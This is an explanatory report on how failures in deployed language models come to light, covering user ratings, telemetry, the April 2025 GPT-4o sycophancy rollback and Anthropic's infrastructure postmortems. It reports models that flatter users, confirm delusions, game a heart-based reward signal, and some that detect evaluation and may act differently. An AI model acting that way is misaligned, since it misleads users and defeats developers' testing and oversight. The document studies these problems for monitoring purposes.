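# How failures in deployed language models become known

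## How a failure in a deployed model becomes known

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do many customer-service tools and programming assistants. A model is deployed once people use it for real purposes and not only in trials. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites earlier research that put ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 at 2.6 billion messages a day.

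Deployed models produce so many responses that some will be failures. A failure is any output or action of a model that is wrong, harmful or contrary to what the user or developer intended, whether or not anyone notices. Examples include an invented reference in a student's essay and a programming assistant deleting a file by mistake.

Developers test their models before release, but the tests catch only some failures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, gives several reasons. Most testing takes place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. A model can also answer the same request differently each time, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good one later. And some models have detected that they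 were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. The remaining failures appear in production traffic, the real requests and responses of a model in use. Their observability is how far anyone can detect and count them from the traces they leave.

### Why a wrong answer sets off no alarm

Operators of ordinary online services rely on monitoring software to alert them when something breaks. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, recommends prioritizing four measurements: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the machines are to capacity. A server that cannot complete a request returns an error code, such as 500. The monitoring software counts these codes and pages an engineer if there are too many.

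Monitoring a server for failed or slow requests does not reveal a false answer from a language model. Suppose a user asks when a treaty took effect and the model gives the wrong year. The server still returns code 200, which means success, and the wrong year takes no longer to generate than the right one and reads just as smoothly. Google lists a success code with the wrong content among the errors that an operator should count, but adds that only end-to-end tests can detect it. In such a test, engineers send a request whose correct result they already know and compare the response with that result. This works for a bank balance, but users of a language model ask questions for which nobody has written down the answer in advance. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such reference answers, known as ground truth, as a barrier to monitoring.

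Software can detect some failures without anyone having to judge the output, such as when a program the model wrote crashes or when the model sends a malformed command to another system. Legal advice, meeting summaries and recipes usually get no such automatic check.

### The steps from failure to knowledge

Where no alarm sounds, discovery depends on a chain of events:

1. The failure leaves a trace, such as a stored conversation, a screenshot or a damaged file.
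2. Someone notices that something is wrong.
3. The notice reaches someone who can act on it, most often at the provider, the company that runs the model and may hold records of its use.
4. Someone recognises the case as part of a pattern.
5. Someone finds the cause.

One good bug report can be enough to locate a fault in ordinary software. The report often comes with a stack trace, a record of which parts of the code were running when the program broke, which an engineer can use to find the faulty line. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* that AI models provide no such trace. A single wrong output may be a random slip, so developers need many reports of the same problem, plus further evidence, before they can say that the model fails systematically on, for instance, photographs taken outdoors. *Aggregated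 Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) responds to the same need by proposing a standing mechanism that would collect reports from people affected by a system and combine them into an evaluation of it.

Public health researchers have studied a similar chain of reporting steps. According to *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2011), a case of food poisoning enters US laboratory statistics only if the patient seeks care, someone submits a specimen, the laboratory tests for the right germ and identifies it, and the result reaches the health authorities. For most illnesses with bloody diarrhoea, the researchers assumed that 35% of patients seek care and 36% of those submit a sample. For milder illness, the figures were 18% and 19%. At these rates, samples from only about 13% of the severe cases and 3% of the mild ones reach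 a laboratory.

The chance that a model's failure is discovered is the chance that it leaves a trace, times the chance that someone then notices it, times the chance that word of it then reaches someone who can act, and so on for each later step. If there are five steps and each succeeds half the time, the chance of discovery is about 3%.

User reports are more likely to reveal a failure that recurs in the same form than one that is just as common in total but takes a different form each time. In an invented example, a model produces 10,000 failures in a month. Users notice 20% of them, or 2,000, and report 2% of those, so the provider receives 40 reports. If the failures are of 25 equally common kinds, such as false citations, botched unit conversions and misread tables, each kind occurs 400 times and produces 1.6 reports on average. If the provider's staff investigate once five reports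 describe the same problem, each kind has about a 2% chance of being investigated, and more likely than not none of the 25 will be. A single kind that accounted for 2,500 of the failures would produce about ten reports and almost certainly lead to an investigation.

A reporting rate of 2% is not far from real figures in medicine. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review article, cites research that found that health professionals left as many as 94% of drug side effects unreported.

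Severe harms are more likely to become known than mild ones, but they can still go unreported. In updated estimates of food poisoning, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated that about 39 people fall ill with *Salmonella* for every case that a laboratory confirms. For invasive *Listeria*, which puts most patients in hospital, the figure is 1.7. Yet the Canadian monitoring programme for drug reactions received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The patients' doctors can hardly have overlooked the illness, but in most cases nobody reported it to the programme.

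Epidemiologists can estimate total cases from confirmed cases because separate surveys have measured how many cases are lost at each step before confirmation. A provider that has only 40 user reports can't do this, because it doesn't know what share of failures users notice or report. The 40 reports could come from 400 failures, if users noticed half of them and reported a fifth of those they noticed. Even with a sound estimate of the number of failures, the provider needs to know the total amount of use to work out how often the model fails, since 10,000 failures is 1% of a million responses but 0.001% of a billion.

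The chance that a failure becomes known is the product of the chances at each step in the chain, and each step also adds delay. Detection lag is the time between a failure and its discovery by someone able to act on it. It includes the time a user takes to realise that an answer was wrong, the time a report waits in a queue and the time until enough similar reports have accumulated. For a rare failure, the wait for similar reports can be the longest, and the model keeps failing in the meantime.

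### Who can see what

Different parties hold different parts of the knowledge needed for a failure to become known. A user sees only one or a few conversations, but knows what the request was for and may later learn whether the answer was correct. If the model misstates a tenant's notice period, the tenant will find out when the landlord objects, but cannot tell whether the model has given thousands of other people the same wrong answer.

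The provider may hold records of millions of conversations, along with ratings and usage statistics, and could in principle count how often a given error occurs, but it rarely learns what happened after a conversation ended. Even the purpose of a request can be unclear. Rao and colleagues note that the developers of Clio, a tool the AI company Anthropic uses to analyse how people use its models, acknowledge that it cannot determine for certain what users intend.

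A business often sits between the model's provider and its users, having built the model into its own product, such as an airline's booking assistant. The airline knows its refund rules and can recognise a false statement about them that the provider might find plausible, but it knows little about how the model works internally or about failures at other companies. Information passes poorly in both directions. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research that developers do not know how others use their models unless the deploying business monitors that use or passes on what its customers report, and they note that privacy commitments to business customers can block such sharing. An employer may not even know which models its staff use, since some use personal accounts for work. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central company that holds records.

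The public learns about failures from what users choose to post, what journalists report, and what companies and researchers publish. One workshop participant complained that efforts to track AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A user or reporter can establish that a model gave dangerous advice, but only someone who controls the model or the product around it can change what it does next.

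News of failures travels through four channels:

- Explicit feedback is what users deliberately send about a response, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report.
- Social media posts and news stories make a failure public, so that the provider learns of it along with everyone else.
- Telemetry consists of measurements that software records automatically during use, such as error counts, retries and abandoned sessions; it covers users who never complain, but it registers what they did and not whether the answer was right.
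- Log review means reading stored conversations to find failures, a job for people or for another model, and it can work when the user has given no sign of trouble.

According to Potts and Sudhof, product teams generally watch completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores, and also have to do a lot of manual reading. The reading matters because a system that looked only for overt signs of trouble would, by their estimate, catch just 12% of failures.

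### Does wide use bring failures to light?

Some developers treat release as a way to make models safer. Under a policy they call iterative deployment, they put a system into use, learn from what goes wrong and apply the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from about March 2025, says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The argument depends on a view of AI progress as continuous, in which each system is a modest step beyond the last and experience with the present one is the best preparation for the next.

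OpenAI has written that in the years after it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too eager to please, the company conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its tests would not catch everything, and said that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems.

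Research on older systems supports the claim that users can together notice problems and find patterns that a developer's staff missed. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) lists search engines, rating sites and translation systems in which ordinary users exposed harmful behaviour that expert auditors had failed to detect. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday algorithm auditing*, compared several such cases and found a common course: someone notices a problem and alerts others, people test the system and form hypotheses about what it is doing, and eventually there is a remedy.

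One criticism of the policy comes from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. Fortune (2025) reported his objection that the company's statement tilts it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His concern is the burden of proof. A developer that relies on use to reveal the dangers will have little such evidence when it decides whether to release the model.

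The other objection concerns observability more directly. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) agrees that trying things and fixing what breaks works well in most fields, but argues that it works only when people can see what broke: "If we can't see the problem, we can't iterate on it." He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon make the programs stop issuing messages, so the programs fail silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's judgements of their responses. The training removes errors that the judges notice and favours errors they systematically overlook.

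In the invented month of 10,000 failures, if the provider trained the model until all 2,000 noticed failures disappeared, complaints would fall to zero and 8,000 failures would remain. A defender of gradual release could fairly call that an improvement. But the provider would have lost its only sign that anything was wrong, and the lack of complaints would look like success.

Wentworth worries mainly about a future catastrophe, though he notes that the mechanism does not require a highly capable model. In its statement, OpenAI proposes to assess models both before and after deployment rather than rely on release alone. For risks it judges unacceptable, it foresees testing in secure settings or giving access only to trusted users.

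The examples in favour of wide use show that users find failures experts miss, but they can't show how much users miss, because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Estimating the rest requires checking conversations whether or not anyone complained. Even that would not catch everything. Wentworth gives the historical example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did its damage over decades, on a scale that no laboratory test of the fuel could have shown.

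## Ratings and complaints from users

The user who made a request is often the first to see that the response was bad, and explicit feedback is the most direct way to tell the provider. Users click rating buttons, attach comments to their ratings, file bug reports, and email support staff or, sometimes, the chief executive.

### How providers collect and use feedback

Most chat assistants show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside each response. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how these buttons worked in ChatGPT in May 2023. Clicking either one opened a window where the user could write a comment and tick boxes about whether the response was helpful, honest and harmless. Users who asked for a second response could mark it as better than the first, worse or the same. By May 2024, OpenAI had replaced the empty text box with a list of complaint categories,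 and it sometimes asked users to choose between two responses shown side by side. Users could not change their feedback after sending it, even if they later found out that an answer they had given a thumbs-up was wrong.

When a user rates a response, the provider often receives more than the rating. Anthropic says that a thumbs up or thumbs down on Claude.ai anonymously shares the full text of the conversation with the company, and that it keeps rated conversations longer than others. Staff can then read what the user asked and what the model answered.

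Written reports take more work to interpret. Cabrera and colleagues asked people to describe image-recognition errors with short tags, but found that people needed whole sentences to explain what had gone wrong. They then built a tool that places similar reports near one another on a map, so that developers can spot recurring complaints and collect more examples to test them. They concluded that the method suits tasks in which users can understand the input and see the output. A person who asks for a summary of a contract they have not read would have difficulty reporting what the summary left out.

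Providers use ratings to compare versions of a model. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, keeps the rest on the old one and compares how the two groups respond. Providers also train models on feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used reports of false statements by ChatGPT, along with other labelled data, to make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5.

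Meta has used reactions to forecast how users will receive a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which responses from the company's assistant would receive a heart emoji. They used it to score ten successive versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version. They propose using the score, alongside accuracy and safety checks, to decide whether to release a version.

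Users seldom learn what happened to their feedback. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, 11% said they had received a follow-up.

### How few responses get a rating

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a programming assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 of the assistant's replies (0.6%), in 2% of the conversations. The researchers attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work to click a button.

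Other systems have higher and lower rates. On Meta's assistant, where users have to press and hold a message to react, about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The highest figures come from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the US public in August 2022, partly to gather research data. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that users liked about 2% of its messages and disliked another 2%. These users had chosen to try an experimental chatbot, so they were presumably more willing to rate messages than developers working to a deadline.

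A provider could truthfully report very different rating rates depending on whether it counts users, conversations or messages. In the BlenderBot data, 31% of users gave at least one rating, 19% of conversations contained one, and about 4% of messages had one.

Users can be dissatisfied with a response without rating it. Nam and colleagues had a language model read each developer's next message for pleasure or annoyance, and it labelled about 7% of all messages as negative. That is roughly 2,500 messages, compared with 200 ratings of any kind. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels, so the developers expressed displeasure to the assistant at least ten times as often as they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Praise was much rarer, at about 1% of messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports a similar rate of positive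 feedback, 1.25% of user messages, in another set of conversations, and explains that satisfied users often just leave.

Users who give feedback differ somewhat from those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. Of the 78 respondents who gave a reason for never having used the feedback features, about a third had not known they existed. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the tool or report a technical problem. Concern about social or ethical effects was the least common of the listed motives.

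The survey can't show how common feedback is. Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback and recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, so unsurprisingly 84% of respondents had given it. They warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT's users. The survey is better evidence about motives, and it suggests that a provider will hear more about bugs than about, say, an answer that treats a group of people unfairly.

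Low response would matter less if users rated good and bad responses equally often, but nothing guarantees that. Let f be the share of responses that are failures, d the chance that a failure gets a thumbs-down, and u the chance that a sound response gets a thumbs-up. If users click in no other circumstances, the share of thumbs-down among all ratings is

fd / (fd + (1 − f)u).

Suppose 5% of responses are failures, and users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the failures and a thumbs-up to 0.5% of the sound responses. Thumbs-down then make up 17% of ratings. If satisfied users become half as likely to click, for example because a redesign made the button less prominent, that share rises to 30% even though the model is no worse. The provider sees only this share and doesn't know how often users reject failures or approve sound responses.

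Trends in user ratings are hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that thumbs-up rose from 73% of all ratings of Anthropic's Claude in December 2024 to 84% in July 2025. Claude may have improved, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, or the same people may have been rating different kinds of conversation. Trends in complaints are no easier to interpret, as Anthropic found when users reported a decline in Claude's quality in 2025.

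### Pleasing responses and correct ones

Even if every user rated every response, the ratings would measure satisfaction rather than correctness. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct response they do not understand, or satisfied with one that is plausible but subtly wrong. A user who does not notice an error has no reason to click thumbs-down.

Xu and colleagues checked how well users' ratings of BlenderBot's messages matched independent judgements. They had three paid raters assess each message in a sample and took the majority view. The raters considered 90% of the liked messages good, but also 82% of the messages that had received no reaction, so a like added little information. A dislike added more, but the raters still considered about half of the disliked messages good across all the reasons users gave. The share was 38% for messages marked as off topic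 and 53% for those marked as nonsensical.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of bad messages that users marked with a thumbs-down. If the sample is representative, about 460,000 of the 2.6 million messages without a reaction were bad. Users disliked only about 29,000 bad messages and liked another 5,000, so by this estimate they gave a thumbs-down to around 6% of BlenderBot's bad messages. The estimate mostly covers visible faults, such as ignoring the question, because the raters had no special knowledge and could miss a false statement as easily as a user could. BlenderBot was also much weaker than today's models, and its faults were probably easier to see.

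The gap between pleasing and correct responses matters more when a company trains on the ratings. Han and colleagues trained a version of Meta's assistant with three reward signals, which are scores used in training to make some responses more likely than others. One signal came from their heart-predicting model, and the other two scored helpfulness and safety. With the heart signal at its strongest setting, users gave 28% more hearts in a live A/B test. The assistant's tone became more bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the heart signal had too much weight, the model began ending responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing more of what the score was supposed to measure.

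The heart-predicting model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart to an assistant that has declined a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety signal to offset the bias. At a milder setting, the assistant gained 9.7% more hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues conclude that developers can train on user reactions if they balance them carefully against other aims. OpenAI failed to balance them properly in the spring of 2025.

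### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The next update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

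The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They say more bluntly that OpenAI had put too much weight in training on the exchanges that users liked.

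Before release, the update did well on nearly everything OpenAI measured. It passed the company's standard tests, none of which checked for sycophancy. The engineers had produced many candidate versions and tried the best few on a small number of users. According to four employees, users in these A/B tests preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

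The warning came from experienced OpenAI staff who talk with each new version at length in what the company calls a vibe check. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. Either way, managers gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few people's unease.

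OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users started complaining at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

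User feedback helped cause the failure and helped expose it within days. The ratings and the complaints contained different information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records a user's reaction to one response, and a single compliment is pleasant. The people who complained had noticed that the model praised everything. The user with the cereal cafe had in effect tested this by proposing an idea that deserved no praise. Nobody can find a pattern like that in average ratings without already suspecting it and looking for it.

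The complaints also had limits. They came from ChatGPT's most vocal users and were about a sudden and very obvious change. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. Yet that version stayed the default, in part because OpenAI did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and programming it had brought. The company did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

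An earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and the company's strategy chief later said that the emails had alerted the company to the new behaviour. Because these users were delighted, a support desk that sorted its mail by how unhappy the customer was would have ranked their emails last.

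OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model based on testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

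### High ratings for potentially harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues used only data from Anthropic to look for a similar mismatch between approval and harm in conversations with Claude. They studied disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a user's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The corresponding effects of a conversation are reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion. In an example from Anthropic, a person in a troubled relationship asks whether their partner is being manipulative. Claude could distort the person's beliefs by agreeing without question, their values by telling them to put self-protection first, and their actions by drafting a hostile message that they send unchanged.

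A transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to such an outcome. They took 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove irrelevant ones, such as routine programming help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. A severe grade for reality distortion meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. Another step grouped and summarised similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats.

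The researchers checked the graders against human labels. More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of the human grade, and the first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a moderate case graded as severe counts as a match. The researchers say their rates give a broad picture and are not precise estimates.

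Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, there would be about 76,000 cases of severe potential for reality distortion daily.

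The researchers also applied the same graders to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, because the December sample did not show what users thought of these conversations. Of the ratings, 80% were thumbs-up. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A provider that looked for problems by reading conversations with a thumbs-down would tend to miss them.

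The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user reporting that they had sent the message Claude drafted and wished they hadn't. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average in conversations with signs of value judgement or action distortion. It stayed above average in those with signs of reality distortion, where users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator.

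The method partly explains the reversal. The graders often recognised value and action distortion by expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They recognised reality distortion by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which go naturally with approval. The result still bears on which failures become known, because ratings can register a harm once the user has recognised it and returned to the same conversation to say so. A person who goes on believing something false does not recognise the harm, and many who do feel regret will not return to tell the chatbot.

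Sharma and colleagues are cautious about the feedback data. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and they probably do so more often when it went notably well or badly, so the rated set likely contains too many of both. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so the researchers could not tell which response pleased the user. They also could not tell how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Users may therefore have rated risky conversations higher because they liked the distortion, or because they liked the warmth or attention that came with it.

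The same caution applies to the trend. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from around June. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers could not determine its cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also have given people fewer plain errors to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of what they rated.

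Approval of this kind need not directly shape a model's behaviour. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores responses during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The preference model did not favour such replies, as users apparently did, but using its scores in training would have done little to remove them.

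## Telling a real drop in quality from ordinary complaints

Users complain about every widely used model, even when nothing has gone wrong. When complaints increase, the provider has to work out whether the model has got worse. Telemetry is a natural place to look because it also covers users who never complain.

### What telemetry records

Telemetry is most useful when a service stops working. In November 2025, Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, began returning more error messages than usual. According to OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025), Codex fully recovered about four hours after the company identified the problem.

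A bad answer returns no error message, so engineers look for indirect signs of poor quality:

- Latency is the time a response takes. A longer wait can mean that the model is going round in circles, or only that the servers are busy. A shorter one can mean that the model is reasoning less.
- Retries are repeated attempts, either by a user who asks again or by a model whose last step failed. Some users ask again because they want a second version of a good answer.
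- Edits are the changes a user makes to the model's text or code before keeping it. Heavy editing suggests a poor draft, but light editing may only mean that the user didn't check it.
- Abandoned sessions are those that users leave without finishing. They may have given up, or they may have got what they needed.
- Error counts include small failures within a task, such as a change to a file that the software rejected. They are the most direct of these signs, but they exist only where software can check the step.

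OpenAI's Codex team used most of these signs in October 2025, after several weeks of growing public complaints. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product statistics had shown a problem. Tibo (2025) described the investigation for the team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. Users had said that tasks were taking much longer, yet average latency had improved. Engineers read some of the sessions users had sent in and saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so a task could take longer even though the service was responding faster.

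OpenAI's team also trained statistical models to predict whether users would keep using Codex from hour to hour, based on their software version, operating system, subscription plan and the hardware that handled their requests. Direct tests had found that some older machines performed slightly worse. The predictions gave some support to this finding, and OpenAI retired those machines. The investigation found several small faults of this kind but no single large one that explained the complaints.

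### Why complaints arrive when nothing has changed

Chance alone produces some complaints. If 5% of responses are failures, a person who makes 20 requests a day will see one failure a day on average, but about 1.6% of such users will see four or more on any given day. Among a million users, that is about 16,000 people who could reasonably think the model got worse overnight.

Users also change how they use a model. In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion, someone who runs a consumer product built on a language model wrote that the most active users always said the model was getting worse, even when every available statistic showed it improving. The operator suspected that these users' conversations had grown longer, their projects had become more complicated, and their expectations had risen. Several times the operator announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users wrote in to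 praise the return of the old performance.

This is one anonymous person's account, but the Codex investigation supports part of it. When a Codex conversation gets too long for the model to process, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. This had been happening in a growing share of sessions, and tests confirmed that the model did worse with each summary. A provider that checked only whether the model had changed would have dismissed these users' complaints, even though their results had become worse.

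The operator added that real faults do sometimes occur, and that they go undetected for far too long because users' reports are so noisy.

### How a serious fault disappears in an average

Suppose 5% of a model's responses are failures, and a bug raises the rate to 25% for 1% of requests. The provider's average failure rate rises only to 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 25% = 5.2%, even though the model fails five times as often for the people affected.

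To detect the change, the provider could grade one sample of responses from before the bug and another from after it. A rule of thumb gives the number of responses needed in each sample:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. The measured difference between two samples of size n has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Engineers who want false alarms in only 5% of comparisons must ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They will catch a real change 80% of the time if it is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², or about 16p(1 − p)/d².

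For traffic as a whole, d is 0.002 and p is about 0.05, so each sample needs about 190,000 graded responses. If the engineers grade only the kind of request that the bug affects, d is 0.2 and p is 0.15, so about 50 responses per sample are enough.

Engineers who don't know which requests to examine could divide traffic into 100 equal slices by model, hardware and software version, and compare each slice with its own past. At the usual threshold, about five slices would appear to have changed by chance. A stricter threshold that keeps the risk of any false alarm near 5% raises the requirement to about 120 responses per slice, or 12,000 in each sample. That is far fewer than 190,000, but the search works only if the provider has recorded what distinguishes the affected requests and thinks to divide traffic by it.

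During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that handled the conversation. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It still missed a bug that a user, Fitch, later described in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. From 1 October 2025, Codex deleted certain settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. On some computers used for scientific work, programs then switched without warning to slower code, and a test calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. Most users had no such set-up and noticed nothing. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the bug's release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

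### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025

Anthropic has published two engineering postmortems on periods when complaints about Claude proved justified: *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Together they describe six faults.

| Fault | Start | First fix or reversal | Days | Use affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
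| Stray characters in responses | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Some requests to three models; no share given |
| Likely words wrongly discarded | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9–18 | Haiku 3.5 and probably others; no share given |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Most Claude Code users |
| Reasoning deleted during a session | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Sessions resumed after an hour's pause; no share given |
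| Limit on the length of responses | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Claude Code users on three models; no share given |

The first signs were user reports in early August 2025, which Anthropic found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. It told the public on 9 September in a status notice titled *Model output quality* (2025).

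The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer conversations. Anthropic has not published how often those servers gave bad answers. If the bug raised the failure rate on affected requests from 5% to 25%, as in the example above, detecting it in overall traffic when it affected 0.8% of requests would take about 300,000 graded responses per sample. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the bug much more common. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests, and fewer than 1,000 responses per sample would have been enough to detect it.

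Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change. The reports also conflicted, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. Some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. When bad answers cluster like this, they are also harder to detect than the rule of thumb suggests, because the rule treats every response as independent.

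The second bug occasionally made the model choose tokens (the pieces of text it writes one at a time) that should almost never have appeared. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. Software can search for misplaced characters without judging whether the answer is correct, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its release process.

The third bug was much harder to diagnose. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random from the likely ones. On some of its chips, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations that mixed two levels of numerical precision, fixed that and removed the workaround in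 August 2025. But the workaround had also been hiding a flaw in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The flaw came and went depending on which operations the chip had just run and whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still answer a test question correctly. Privacy controls also slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025).

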